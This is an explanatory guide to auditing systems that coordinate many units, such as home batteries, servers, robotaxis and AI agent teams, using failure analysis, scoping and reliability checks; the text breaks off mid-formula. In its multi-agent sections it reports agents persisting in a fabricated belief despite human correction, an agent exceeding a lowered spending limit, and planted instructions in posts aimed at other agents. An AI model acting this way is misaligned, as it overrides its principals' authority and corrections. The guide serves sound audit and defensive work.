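# How to audit automated systems that coordinate many autonomous units

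## What is audited when software coordinates many units

Many services now rely on software that directs a large number of separate machines or programs. An electricity company can run thousands of home batteries as if they were one power station. A cloud provider spreads work over rows of servers, a robotaxi company sends driverless cars to passengers, and an office may hand a task to a team of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and acts. The batteries, servers, cars and agents are the units. The software that directs them is the coordinator, whether it is one program or several acting together. An audit examines the evidence about how such a system can fail, and the auditor must be free to disagree with the company that runs it.

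Auditing these systems is difficult partly because they act faster than people can follow. *Virtual Power Plant Architecture and Resilient Design* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2026), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes a Rocky Mountain Power programme in the United States in which customers' batteries can help rebalance the grid in as little as three seconds. Nobody approves each response, so an auditor has to judge the system from its design, tests and records.

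### The control cycle

A virtual power plant is a collection of small energy devices, such as batteries, solar panels and thermostats, that one operator runs like a single power station. Its software repeats a cycle. For example, a hypothetical plant might have 10,000 home batteries that can each deliver 5 kilowatts, and the grid operator might want 30 megawatts between six and seven o'clock one evening.

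Shortly before six, the batteries report their charge and whether they are free to act, and the coordinator receives 9,200 reports. It forecasts that 8,000 of those batteries will have enough charge for the full hour and orders each of the 8,000 to deliver 3.75 kilowatts, for a total of 30 megawatts. The orders go out over the internet. Some never arrive and others reach households that have opted out for the night, so only 7,440 batteries act. The meters record 27.9 megawatts. In the next cycle, the coordinator registers the shortfall of 2.1 megawatts and raises each order to about 4.03 kilowatts.

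Every stage of the cycle can leave a record, and these records may disagree. Here 8,000 orders produced 7,440 responses, so a log of orders alone would overstate what the plant did. Orders and responses can also pass through several companies. Culler and colleagues cite Green Mountain Power, a utility that runs one battery programme on a platform supporting six manufacturers and another on Tesla's platform with Tesla's own batteries.

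In a cloud data centre, the units are servers, which report their load and health at short intervals. The coordinator estimates how much capacity the waiting jobs need and assigns each job to a server. Health checks then show which jobs are running, and the coordinator moves jobs from any server that has stopped reporting to another.

Robotaxis report their position, battery charge and whether they have a passenger. The coordinator forecasts where people will ask for rides, assigns trips and sends cars to charge. Each car drives itself, so the coordinator gives it only a destination, and the car reports back when it arrives or gets stuck.

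In a team of AI agents, one agent often acts as coordinator. It splits up the task, assigns the parts and reads the results before deciding what to do next. Its orders and the other agents' reports are often ordinary sentences, which are easier to misread than a figure in kilowatts. For this reason, Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, suggests a fixed format for handoffs between agents.

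### Central, hierarchical and distributed coordination

How easily an auditor can inspect the cycle depends on where the decisions are made. Under central coordination, one program collects every report and issues every order, so the auditor has one set of decision rules and one log of inputs and outputs to read. However, the log shows only what reached the coordinator, which can differ from the true state of the units. A central system also has a single point of failure, a weakness that the *Review of Virtual Power Plant Response Capability Assessment and Optimization Dispatch* (2025) notes in conventional designs. Culler and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a researcher in the United Kingdom found that a virtual power plant platform signed its access tokens with a key weak enough to crack. The flaw exposed about 60,000 installations with a combined capacity of some 200 megawatts,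 and inspecting the batteries themselves would not have revealed it.

Hierarchical coordination passes decisions down through levels. A grid operator may give a target to a virtual power plant, whose software divides it among several manufacturers' platforms, which then send orders to the batteries. An auditor can check each level separately by comparing the target it received with the result it returned. Checking the handoffs between levels is harder because each level tends to pass on totals, so a report of 27.9 megawatts doesn't show which batteries stayed idle. The levels may also belong to different companies that keep separate records on separate clocks. Orders can conflict as well, for instance when the grid operator calls for more power from a street whose cable is already at its limit.

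In fully distributed coordination, no program has information about the whole system. Each unit follows its own rule and acts on what it measures or what its neighbours send it. The rule may be short enough to read in an afternoon, and losing one unit does little harm. But there is no log of system-wide decisions, because no program makes them. An auditor has to collect records from many units and align their timestamps, or simulate thousands of units following the rule to see how they behave together. The *Review of Virtual Power Plant Response Capability Assessment and Optimization Dispatch* describes a move toward distributed coordination for scale and resilience.

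Real systems often mix these forms. A robotaxi fleet, for example, has central dispatch and cars that drive themselves, so an auditor has to identify which program made each decision.

### Faults, failures and how they multiply

An auditor has to distinguish a fault from a failure, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual definitions. A **failure** is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An **error** is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a **fault** is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Suppose a programmer writes code that reads kilowatts as watts. The mistake in the code is the fault, the wrong target in the coordinator's memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the plant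 delivers a thousandth of the power it promised. Until the code runs, the fault is dormant. The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025 resulted from a dormant timing fault. As "adjudged" implies, naming a fault is a judgement about causes, which another investigator may dispute.

A **failure mode** is the form a failure takes. A virtual power plant can deliver too little power, deliver it late, or keep delivering after the order ends. A robotaxi fleet can leave cars standing in the road, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Some modes are easy to overlook because the units keep working. When attackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in February 2022, about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany kept turning, but their operators could no longer monitor or control them remotely, according to Culler and colleagues.

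**Intermittency** means that units come and go, so the number able to respond changes from moment to moment. Energy engineers mostly use the word for the varying output of solar and wind power, but it applies equally to an electric car whose owner unplugs it and drives to work.

A **common-cause failure** is the failure of many units for one shared reason, such as a software update that shuts down every battery of one make. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary defines it as the failure, from a single cause, of items that would otherwise be considered independent, and adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. For example, if two servers are each down 1% of the time, independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If they share a power supply that is itself down 0.1% of the time, that figure rises to about 0.11%, eleven times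 as high. More reliable servers would barely lower it, because the power supply accounts for most of it.

In a **cascade**, one failure causes others, which cause more. For example, a server stops, its work moves to its neighbours, and the extra load stops them too. ps-wiki's *Cascading* gives the standard wording for power grids, taken from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, as "the uncontrolled successive loss of System Elements triggered by an incident at any location". A false belief can spread similarly through a team of AI agents. Gradient Institute describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that a real list had existed and become corrupted. The whole group began trying to recover it,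 although people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

Common-cause failures and cascades can look alike from outside, since many units stop within a short time in both. In a cascade, one failure leads to another, whereas common-cause failures "are not consequences of each other", according to ISO wording reproduced in *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry glossary IADC Lexicon. Variety among the units protects against a shared cause, while limits on what passes between units protect against a cascade. A single event can involve both. For example, agents that run on the same language model tend to have the same blind spots, so each is less likely to catch an error that another passes on.

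### Verification, monitoring and audit

**Verification** checks whether the system meets its specification, the written statement of what it should do. **Monitoring** tracks what the system is doing now. In an **audit**, someone able to disagree with the operator examines the evidence.

Suppose the battery plant's specification requires each battery to respond within ten seconds of an order. For verification, engineers test a battery in the laboratory, measure a response time of eight seconds and record a pass. For monitoring, operators watch a control-room screen, which shows 7,900 batteries responding that evening. An auditor asks for six months of meter readings and discovers that the screen counts a battery as responding once it acknowledges an order, whether or not any power flows. The operator's claim about the plant was wrong, even though the laboratory test was sound and the screen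 worked as designed.

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Verification can find only the first kind of failure. To find the second, someone must compare the specification with what the people who depend on the system need, and the people who wrote the specification are badly placed to do that.

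The auditor's freedom to disagree depends on access to the original records and the right to choose which days and units to examine. An auditor who receives only the operator's summaries can check little beyond the arithmetic. An employee of the operator can have this freedom if allowed to report disagreements without the consent of the people who built or run the system, though an outsider will usually find it easier.

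### Why checking every unit separately is not enough

A system can be unsafe even if an auditor has checked every unit and found it correct. Suppose the 10,000 batteries all follow the rule "start charging when the cheap rate begins", and the cheap rate begins at 23:30. Each battery obeys a sensible rule exactly, but at 23:30 all of them switch on in the same second, and demand jumps by 10,000 × 5 kilowatts, or 50 megawatts. Inspecting each unit established that no battery draws more than 5 kilowatts, which implies only that the group never draws more than 50 megawatts. How close the group comes to that limit, and how suddenly, depends on whether the batteries act together, which is a property of the group.

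Possible jumps in electricity demand grow with the number of units. *Resilient EV Charging*, from Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, used scenarios with 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035 and typical home chargers of 7 kilowatts. If 2% of the chargers switched on at once, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts.

One remedy is to make each unit wait for a random time. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require chargers to delay each start or change of rate by a random period of up to 600 seconds. If the 10,000 batteries followed that rule, about 17 would start in an average second and about 30 in the busiest one, so the largest jump would fall from 50 megawatts to roughly 0.15. However, the delay does not apply while a charger is providing "response DSR services", a form of demand-side response, in which customers change their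 consumption to help the grid. This exception makes sense because a response that arrives ten minutes late may be useless, but it means that an auditor cannot count on the delay when a coordinator is using the chargers for such a service.

A random delay softens the jump but does not change the total, because all the batteries are charging ten minutes later. *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) examines this longer effect using charging data from 96 British households. A company had scheduled each car's charging to suit the household's tariff, without considering the load on the local network. The data were used in simulations of networks with 120 and 205 homes. Once more than 30% of the homes had an electric car, a new peak at about one in the morning exceeded the ordinary evening peak. At its highest, the new peak reached 2.4 to 4 times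 the evening level, depending on the network. The charging data were real but the networks were simulated, so the result is better evidence that a threshold exists than that it is 30% on any particular street.

A case from working power grids shows how small each unit's contribution can be. Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and in grids from Iceland to Australia it follows a faint pattern that repeats every minute. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) traced the pattern to backup batteries that draw a brief pulse of current for a routine self-test. On a research campus in Jülich, Germany, they measured one such battery and followed its pulse through the transformers to the 110-kilovolt grid. Close to the battery, on the grid side, the pulse was too faint to see clearly in the raw current, and only a mathematical analysis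 of its rhythm revealed it. Without instructions from a coordinator, batteries in two other buildings drew their extra power just after the start of each minute, week after week, which suggests that they followed a synchronised clock.

In the Nordic grid the swing regularly exceeds 10 millihertz, enough to activate the reserves that keep the frequency steady. Batteries may not be the only source. A smart baking oven on the campus produced a similar pattern, and water turbines may amplify it. The self-test was normal behaviour for the device, so checking one battery against its specification would have given no reason to look further.

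Gradient Institute starts from the same premise for AI agents, that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. An audit therefore has to examine the units, the coordinator and the ways in which they act on one another. Its steps, in order, are:

1. Set the scope and list the ways the system can fail.
2. Check that enough units will respond when the coordinator needs them.
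3. Check whether one failure can spread, or one cause can stop many units.
4. Check whether the system can overload, and whether it recovers.
5. Check the coordination logic for errors of timing and order.
6. Simulate the system and cause failures on purpose, with separate tests for any AI models.
7. Check the safeguards that act on decisions while the system runs.
8. Check the records by using them to reconstruct a failure.
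9. State what the evidence establishes and what it leaves open.

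## Setting the scope and listing the ways the system can fail

Before listing failures, the auditor and the operator have to agree in writing where the system ends. A boundary that includes only the equipment is often too narrow. During a severe heat wave in September 2022, a Tesla pilot programme in California with more than 4,500 participants delivered up to 33 megawatts from home batteries. The state also sent emergency text messages to about 27 million residents, and demand fell by roughly 2,000 megawatts within half an hour. Culler and colleagues add that some areas lost power unnecessarily because of miscommunication with local utilities. An audit of only the batteries and their software would have missed both the fall in demand after the messages and the unnecessary outages.

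A safer rule is to include everything that can change what the units do, or that the coordinator uses to learn what they did, and to give a reason for each exclusion. With AI agents, the boundary can also change after the audit begins. Gradient Institute warns that a company may wrongly assume it governs every agent in a customer service system, because a customer can send their own agent. The scope document therefore needs a date, and the operator has to report any change that affects it.

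The two sides must also agree which losses count. A loss is an outcome that someone affected by the system finds unacceptable. For the battery plant, the list might include an injury, a power cut, a burnt-out transformer, a household without backup power in a storm, and a penalty for missed delivery. The operator will feel the penalty more than the household's empty battery, so the auditor should also ask the people who would bear each loss which losses to include.

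Culler and colleagues rank security measures in three tiers, and an auditor can rank losses the same way. The top tier is for failures that could directly interrupt power, take away control of the devices or leave operators unable to see the current state of the grid. The middle tier is for failures that would slow recovery or weaken the system under stress, and the bottom tier is for failures that mainly affect compliance and administration.

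Finally, the audit needs a standard to judge the system against. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Gradient Institute report, follows the international standard ISO 31000 in separating three questions: what could happen, what can be measured about its likelihood and impact, and whether the risk is acceptable. It leaves the third to each organisation, because the answer depends on the deployment and how much risk the organisation will bear. An audit needs that answer before testing starts, because an operator who sees the results first will be tempted to choose a threshold the plant has already met. For example, the operator might require the plant to deliver at least 95% of the power ordered in 99 events out of 100.

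### Independence and access

The contract should state who pays the auditor, who can end the work early and who decides what to publish. Culler and colleagues recommend that independent organisations, such as national laboratories or accredited security firms, check suppliers' claims under a defined scope and rules of engagement. These rules can stop a test from cutting off customers, but they can also exclude the part of the system most likely to fail. The auditor should therefore list every refused request in the final report.

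Access to code means access to the running version, which may differ from the one in the company's files. For an AI agent, it also means access to the exact model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions. To get original data from a live control network, the auditor can use passive sensors, which copy traffic without being in the path of the orders, and send the copies out through a one-way gateway. Access to staff should include the night shift, who know which alarms staff routinely ignore.

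The operator may not have the right to grant all of this. A supplier may own the code, and a cloud contract may restrict who sees the data, so the auditor should read the service agreements before promising a particular test.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health, safety and property. An AI system that disconnects an overloaded line probably qualifies, but one that only picks the cheapest hour to charge batteries may not. The auditor should ask for the operator's classification and the reasons for it.

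The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the data used to develop it, and document its design. The system must also log events, allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The organisation that uses it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it runs. For critical infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own compliance without an outside body, so its declaration of conformity does not replace an independent audit.

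These duties do not apply yet. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, an auditor can assess a system against the duties but cannot report a breach of them.

American rules for virtual power plants deal mostly with market access. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order 2222 (2020) requires regional grid operators to let groups of small devices compete in wholesale markets. According to Culler and colleagues, the order leaves cybersecurity and digital assurance to state or utility guidance. They recommend protecting the links between a plant's platform and the grid about as strongly as "medium-impact" grid control systems.

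The technical standard IEEE 1547-2018 requires each device to have one open interface. Many devices also have interfaces for owners, manufacturers and plant operators, but the standard's security requirements do not cover these. A plant can therefore comply with both the order and the standard even if no one has examined most of its automated control.

### Mapping what the units share

The first working document is a map of the coordinator, the units and the people involved, with arrows for outgoing orders and returning reports. Each arrow needs a label with the names of its channel and the company that runs it.

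Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes Agentology, a diagram language from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. One kind of Agentology diagram shows a system's structure, and another shows how the system changes as signals pass back and forth. The second kind is useful because a feedback loop that looks harmless in a static diagram may grow stronger with each round. The researchers applied the language to a smart grid with agents at household, aggregator, national and cross-border level.

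The most important part of the map is what the units have in common. For each unit, the auditor records the software version, the time source, the network, the cloud provider and, for an AI agent, the model. The auditor then groups the units by each item they share and adds up the power they deliver. The exposure to item *s* is *E(s) = Σ pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the power delivered by each unit *i* that relies on *s*.

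Each of the 8,000 batteries in the hypothetical plant delivers 3.75 kilowatts but can manage 5, so 6,000 of them could supply the full 30 megawatts if they held enough charge. The plant can therefore lose 2,000 batteries, or 7.5 megawatts, and still meet its target. A map might show these exposures:

| Shared item | Batteries | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One internet provider | 1,600 | 6 MW |
| One manufacturer's software version | 5,200 | 19.5 MW |
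| One time server | 6,400 | 24 MW |
| One cloud region hosting every manufacturer's platform | 8,000 | 30 MW |

Only the loss of the internet provider falls within the margin. The cloud region is also the easiest to miss, because it appears in the manufacturers' contracts rather than the plant's.

The map has to include the suppliers' own suppliers. In March 2020, attackers put malicious code into SolarWinds Orion, network management software that many utilities used. SolarWinds signed the infected updates as genuine and distributed them. By the time the attack was discovered that December, the attackers had reached nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Culler and colleagues note that even organisations without the software may have been exposed through their service providers. They advise asking manufacturers for a bill of materials, a list of the components inside each product.

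The map should include software versions because a patch protects only the devices it is installed on. In May 2024, attackers took over monitoring devices at solar sites in Japan and used them for bank fraud. The supplier had released patches between 2021 and 2023, but the operators had not applied them.

The auditor should also mark the links between the plant's platform and the grid operators, because anyone who takes control of one can shift the output of thousands of devices without breaking into any of them.

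AI agents may not fail independently even if they run on models with different names. Gradient Institute cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Working up from the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the United States military introduced in the late 1940s, starts with the parts on the map. For each part, the analyst writes down its function and every way it could fail to perform that function. The analyst then traces each failure's effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole system, and records the likely cause and how someone would detect the failure.

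Next come three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying them gives a risk priority number, and the team starts with the highest. Three rows for the battery plant might look like this:

| Part and failure mode | Effect on the plant | Severity | Frequency | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A battery's internet link drops | 3.75 kW missing | 2 | 9 | 2 | 36 |
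| A battery's charge sensor reads too high | One battery stops early | 3 | 4 | 8 | 96 |
| The coordinator's clock runs ten minutes slow | 30 MW arrives late | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |

The last two rows have the same product, although one concerns a single battery and the other the whole plant. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and multiplying them can hide the most important failure. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

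FMEA produces a list that another engineer can check line by line. But it usually covers one failed part at a time, with everything else working. The list would not include the 10,000 batteries that all begin charging at 23:30, because no part has failed. The analyst can partly make up for this by giving each shared item on the map its own row, as the clock has here.

### Working down from the losses

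System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins at the other end. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, who set it out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), treat an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when every part works. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the hazards that could lead to them. If the loss is a household without backup power, the hazard is a battery that has fallen below its owner's reserve.
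2. Draw the control structure, showing who gives orders to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each order, ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe order could come about, and write a requirement that would prevent it.

The third step is to identify how an order can be unsafe. It can be missing, wrong or mistimed, or it can stop too soon or last too long. One example is the order "discharge all batteries at 18:00". The plant must supply the grid with 30 megawatts for an hour. Suppose a typical battery starts with 6 kilowatt-hours, of which its owner wants to keep 2 for a power cut.

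If the coordinator never sends the order on a mild evening, the operator pays a penalty, but the same failure during a heat wave could contribute to a power cut. Each entry in the analysis must therefore include the circumstances in which sending or not sending the order is unsafe.

The order is wrong if the coordinator sends it when discharging would cause harm. Here the problem is that the order goes to all the batteries. Suppose 60 homes on one street deliver 3.75 kilowatts each and use 1 kilowatt each. The surplus is 165 kilowatts, but the street's transformer can safely carry only 150. The order also goes to batteries that the coordinator's forecast had left out because they lacked enough charge for the full hour.

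A simple time zone error can cause mistiming. If the coordinator means 18:00 British Summer Time and the batteries read it as 18:00 Coordinated Universal Time, they start an hour late. The plant delivers nothing during the hour it was paid for, then delivers 30 megawatts that nobody requested.

Discharging takes time, so how the order ends also matters. If the coordinator restarts at 18:40 and the batteries cancel the order when its messages stop, 30 megawatts of output are lost twenty minutes early. If the message to stop at 19:00 gets lost, a typical battery reaches its owner's reserve at 19:04 and is empty at 19:36.

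The fourth step is to look for causes. In the case of the overloaded street, the coordinator may never have received the transformer's limit, or may have used yesterday's. Or it may have chosen the right batteries, but a manufacturer's platform passed the order to every battery on its list. These causes lead to requirements that an auditor can test, such as "no discharge order takes effect on a street whose limit is more than five minutes old".

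Some requirements should be built into the units themselves. If an order includes its own end time, losing the stop message does no harm. Culler and colleagues recommend that each device's own software limit how fast its output may change and how far it may go, so that the limits hold even if an attacker sends the command.

STPA can catch the overloaded street even though the coordinator followed its rules and every battery carried out its orders. It does not estimate how often a failure will happen, and it covers hardware wear less thoroughly. An auditor who has the resources for both methods should use STPA for the orders and FMEA for the equipment.

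### When several organisations govern the agents

AI agents complicate both methods, because an agent can interpret an instruction in an unexpected way or create further agents to help it. Gradient Institute's report of August 2026 offers a way to organise the search. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. The framework has three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

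- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations follow an agreed set of rules.
- In open environments, no central authority exists, and agents meet strangers.

Miscoordination, one of Gradient Institute's four types of failure between agents, is a breakdown between agents that are trying to cooperate. It accounts for about one in three failures in MAST, a catalogue of AI agent failures. In Gradient Institute's example, an office assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure city and the class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

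Propagation and contagion covers the spread of errors, false beliefs, private data and malicious instructions from agent to agent. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read.

Strategic and incentive failures arise when agents serve parties with different interests. The best real-world evidence comes from simpler software, the pricing algorithms used by German petrol stations. After stations adopted them, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

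Infrastructure and environment failures come from the combined effect of many agents on something they share. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the same energy supplier after a small price cut, the supplier may raise its price, and the agents may all switch to another. Gradient Institute introduces the last two types at the federated tier, and all four also apply in open environments.

When one organisation governs the whole system, an auditor can ask it for every log, assemble all the agents in a test environment and send each finding to someone who can act on it. When several organisations are involved, access to one company's systems doesn't extend to the others' unless their shared agreement provides for it. An auditor should check whether the agreement requires joint testing and incident reporting, and whether it defines common terms, since two companies can use the same form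 and mean different things by a field called "deadline".

Mistakes also become harder to undo. In another of Gradient Institute's examples, a buyer mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if the deal were inside one company, but this buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The audit should therefore test whether a change of authority reaches an agent partway through a deal.

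If the other companies refuse to take part, the auditor can test against stand-ins for their agents. Gradient Institute considers this less valid than joint testing because the results depend on guesses about how the real agents work. In an open environment, the auditor doesn't know who all the other parties are and can examine only the operator's own agents. The auditor can assume that any unknown party may be hostile and check how much damage the agents' tools and permissions would allow.

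The tiers also work for machines. A utility that owns both the platform and the batteries can give an auditor full access, but a plant that relies on six manufacturers' systems needs permission from all six.

### How complete the list can be

Nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards, so researchers usually compare methods with one another. Leveson and Thomas argue that STPA finds causes that methods based on component failures miss. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared STPA with one such method, FMEA, on a single car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019) and found similar results. This weakens the claim that STPA always finds more, but it doesn't show whether STPA finds more in fleets. A car is a much simpler case than thousands of units under one coordinator, where more of the hazards come from interactions.

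A common objection is that the list depends on who writes it. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber compared two hospital teams that separately analysed the use of the same antibiotics. The teams described the process in similar ways but listed largely different failures.

Classifying failures depends heavily on judgement, as Gradient Institute's own work shows. In 2025, Reid and colleagues listed six failure modes, including conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors; monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs; and mixed motives. The 2026 report instead treats conformity bias, mixed motives and reliance on similar models as risk factors, conditions that make failures more likely. An auditor would organise the search for failures differently depending on which list they used as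 a template.

Gradient Institute describes its 2026 lists as selective and weighted by current evidence. That evidence leans toward dramatic failures, because public databases record only harms that have become public, and companies rarely publish the less dramatic problems they find internally.

General-purpose agents are harder to assess because conventional risk assessment requires a full list of what a system will do, and no such list exists for an agent that can attempt almost any office task. According to Gradient Institute, many of these systems never get past the trial stage because assessors will not approve them. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until they can be listed. One alternative the institute raises is to have the agent submit each plan for approval, which would replace one large assessment with many small ones.

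An auditor can estimate how many hazards a list leaves out by having two analysts work separately. Suppose the first finds 40 hazards and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards. If she found half of all hazards, there are about 60 in total. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. This calculation assumes that the analysts search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. People with similar training tend to notice the same obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the auditor should treat those 10 as a minimum.

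## Checking that enough units will respond

Almost any list of failures will include too few units responding, and enrolment figures are a poor guide to that risk. LUMA Energy, which operates Puerto Rico's grid, pays households to share power from their batteries during shortages. At the end of September 2025 its programme had 81,004 customers, whose batteries had a combined rating of 498.5 megawatts. LUMA Energy's *Motion to Submit Monthly Status Report on the CBES+ Program* (2025), filed with the island's energy regulator, reports that LUMA called on the batteries for four hours on 29 September and received about 26 megawatts. LUMA also had to cut off 186 megawatts of demand that evening.

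Details in the filing explain much of the gap. Only 40% of enrolled customers (32,392) took part. They delivered about 0.8 kilowatts each, although the average enrolled battery is rated at about 6.2. The average reserve level, the charge kept for the battery's owner, was 73%. That left the programme about 4.2 of the average battery's 15.6 kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 1 kilowatt over four hours. The 73% is the least reliable of these numbers because it comes from the aggregators, the companies that sign up households and control their batteries.

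Participation was low partly because Sunnova, an aggregator, was bankrupt and selling its assets. LUMA paused Sunnova's contract while the new owner sought certification, according to SunStrong Management's *Motion to Request Certification as an Electric Service Company* (2025). El Nuevo Día's *LUMA halts participation of Sunnova customers in energy-sharing program* (2025) reported that Sunnova's customers could not take part until the transfer was complete. Their batteries may still have been charged, online and working, so an auditor who tested only the equipment could have counted them as available.

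### Forecasts, margins and reserves

Operators have several ways to manage units that are only sometimes available, and an auditor can check each one against past records. One way is to forecast how many units will respond. A forecast should include an error range. "Between 7,600 and 8,300 batteries on nine evenings out of ten" is more useful than "8,000 batteries" because the auditor can test it. Over 40 past events, about 36 results should fall inside the range. If only 28 do, the range is too narrow. The auditor needs the forecasts that the coordinator stored before each event, and should check whether misses cluster on hot evenings or holidays.

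Operators also enrol more units than they need and count each one at less than its rated capacity (derating). In *The Demand Side Grid Support Program*, Hledik, Peters and Lohiya (2025) estimated the value of a California programme with about 700 megawatts of home batteries. They counted the batteries at 60% because a battery that runs out after a few hours cannot fully replace a conventional power station. They then applied a factor of 77% to allow for power the batteries would have supplied without the programme. Together these factors reduce 700 megawatts to about 320. An auditor should ask where each factor came from. The 60% was "generally consistent" with a 2021 study of similar resources but was not measured on this fleet.

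Storage can fill a gap for a limited time. A separate 10-megawatt battery that holds 20 megawatt-hours can replace 10 megawatts of missing output for two hours, so the auditor has to check the battery's stored energy as well as its power. A cloud operator keeps idle servers for the same purpose, and a robotaxi company can park charged cars near busy districts. These reserves help only if they don't depend on whatever stopped the other units.

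### Knowing which units are present

A forecast made in the afternoon may be wrong by six o'clock, so the coordinator also needs a current list of the units. It usually builds this list from the units' regular reports. If a unit stops reporting for longer than a set time, called the timeout, the coordinator removes it from the list.

Suppose each of 10,000 batteries reports once a minute and the network loses 2% of the reports at random. If the coordinator excludes a battery after one missed report, about 200 healthy batteries will be excluded at any moment. At 3.75 kilowatts each, that leaves 0.75 megawatts of usable power out of its plans. If it waits for two missed reports in a row, the number of healthy batteries excluded falls to about four, and if it waits for three, to less than one.

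But a battery that has really gone offline can now stay on the list for up to three minutes. If the internet provider that serves 1,600 of the plant's batteries fails, the coordinator will keep counting 6 megawatts that it can no longer direct. That delay matters little when the plant has to deliver for an hour, but it is far too long for a service like the Rocky Mountain Power programme, whose batteries can respond in three seconds.

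The coordinator can instead use a lease, which gives a unit a place on the list, or a task, for a fixed period. The unit has to renew the lease before it expires. If the two lose contact, the lease expires at the same time for both, provided their clocks agree. With an ordinary timeout, a silent unit may still be working on a task that the coordinator has given to another unit.

Choosing the length of a lease involves the same compromise as choosing a timeout. An AI agent that spends ten minutes on a hard problem can look as if it has crashed, and with a short lease it would lose the task. Automatic renewal avoids this but shows only that the program is running. Renewal after each completed step is better evidence of progress, though the lease then has to be longer than the slowest step.

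The right timeout depends on the delays in the network the units use. *Real-time Communications Network Modeling for Critical Virtual Power Plant Applications* reports a delay of about 5 milliseconds and 99.999% reliability, but for a simulated network designed for the purpose. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Open Communication Networks on Load Frequency Control*, cite a demonstration with electric cars on an early mobile data network, where delays ranged from 400 to 2,000 milliseconds, including the battery's response time.

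Two simulations involving the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) tested the effects of late and lost messages. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Physical Grid-Interactive Distributed Energy Resources Control for VPP Dispatch and Regulation*, modelled a local network whose rooftop solar systems had to follow a changing power target. They set a deadline for messages, and about 3% missed it. When a message was late, the receiver used the previous value.

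Late orders to the solar systems made little difference, but late voltage readings to the coordinator threw the plant off its target and made the voltage unsteady. (One sentence in the results attributes these problems to late orders, but the abstract and the rest of the results point to late readings.) Late readings probably do more harm because a late order affects one system, while a late reading can distort the signal the coordinator sends to all of them. An auditor with limited time should therefore test late readings before late orders.

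Wang and colleagues simulated 42,000 electric cars helping a model of the Texas grid recover after it lost a 477-megawatt generator. They tested delays of up to 20 seconds. Longer delays slowed the recovery, and with a 20-second delay the grid's frequency appeared to oscillate. When delays varied from car to car, the average delay mattered more than the spread.

Random message loss had little effect in the same simulation, because losses on different channels tended to offset one another. These losses were independent across channels, so the result doesn't apply to a mobile network failure, which would cut off thousands of cars at once.

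### How much the total can vary

Independence also determines how large a margin the plant needs. The correlation between two units, written ρ, measures how far they tend to be present or absent together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. Suppose a fleet has *N* units, the output of each has variance *σ²*, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for each way of pairing one unit with another:

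*Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ² = Nσ² (1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

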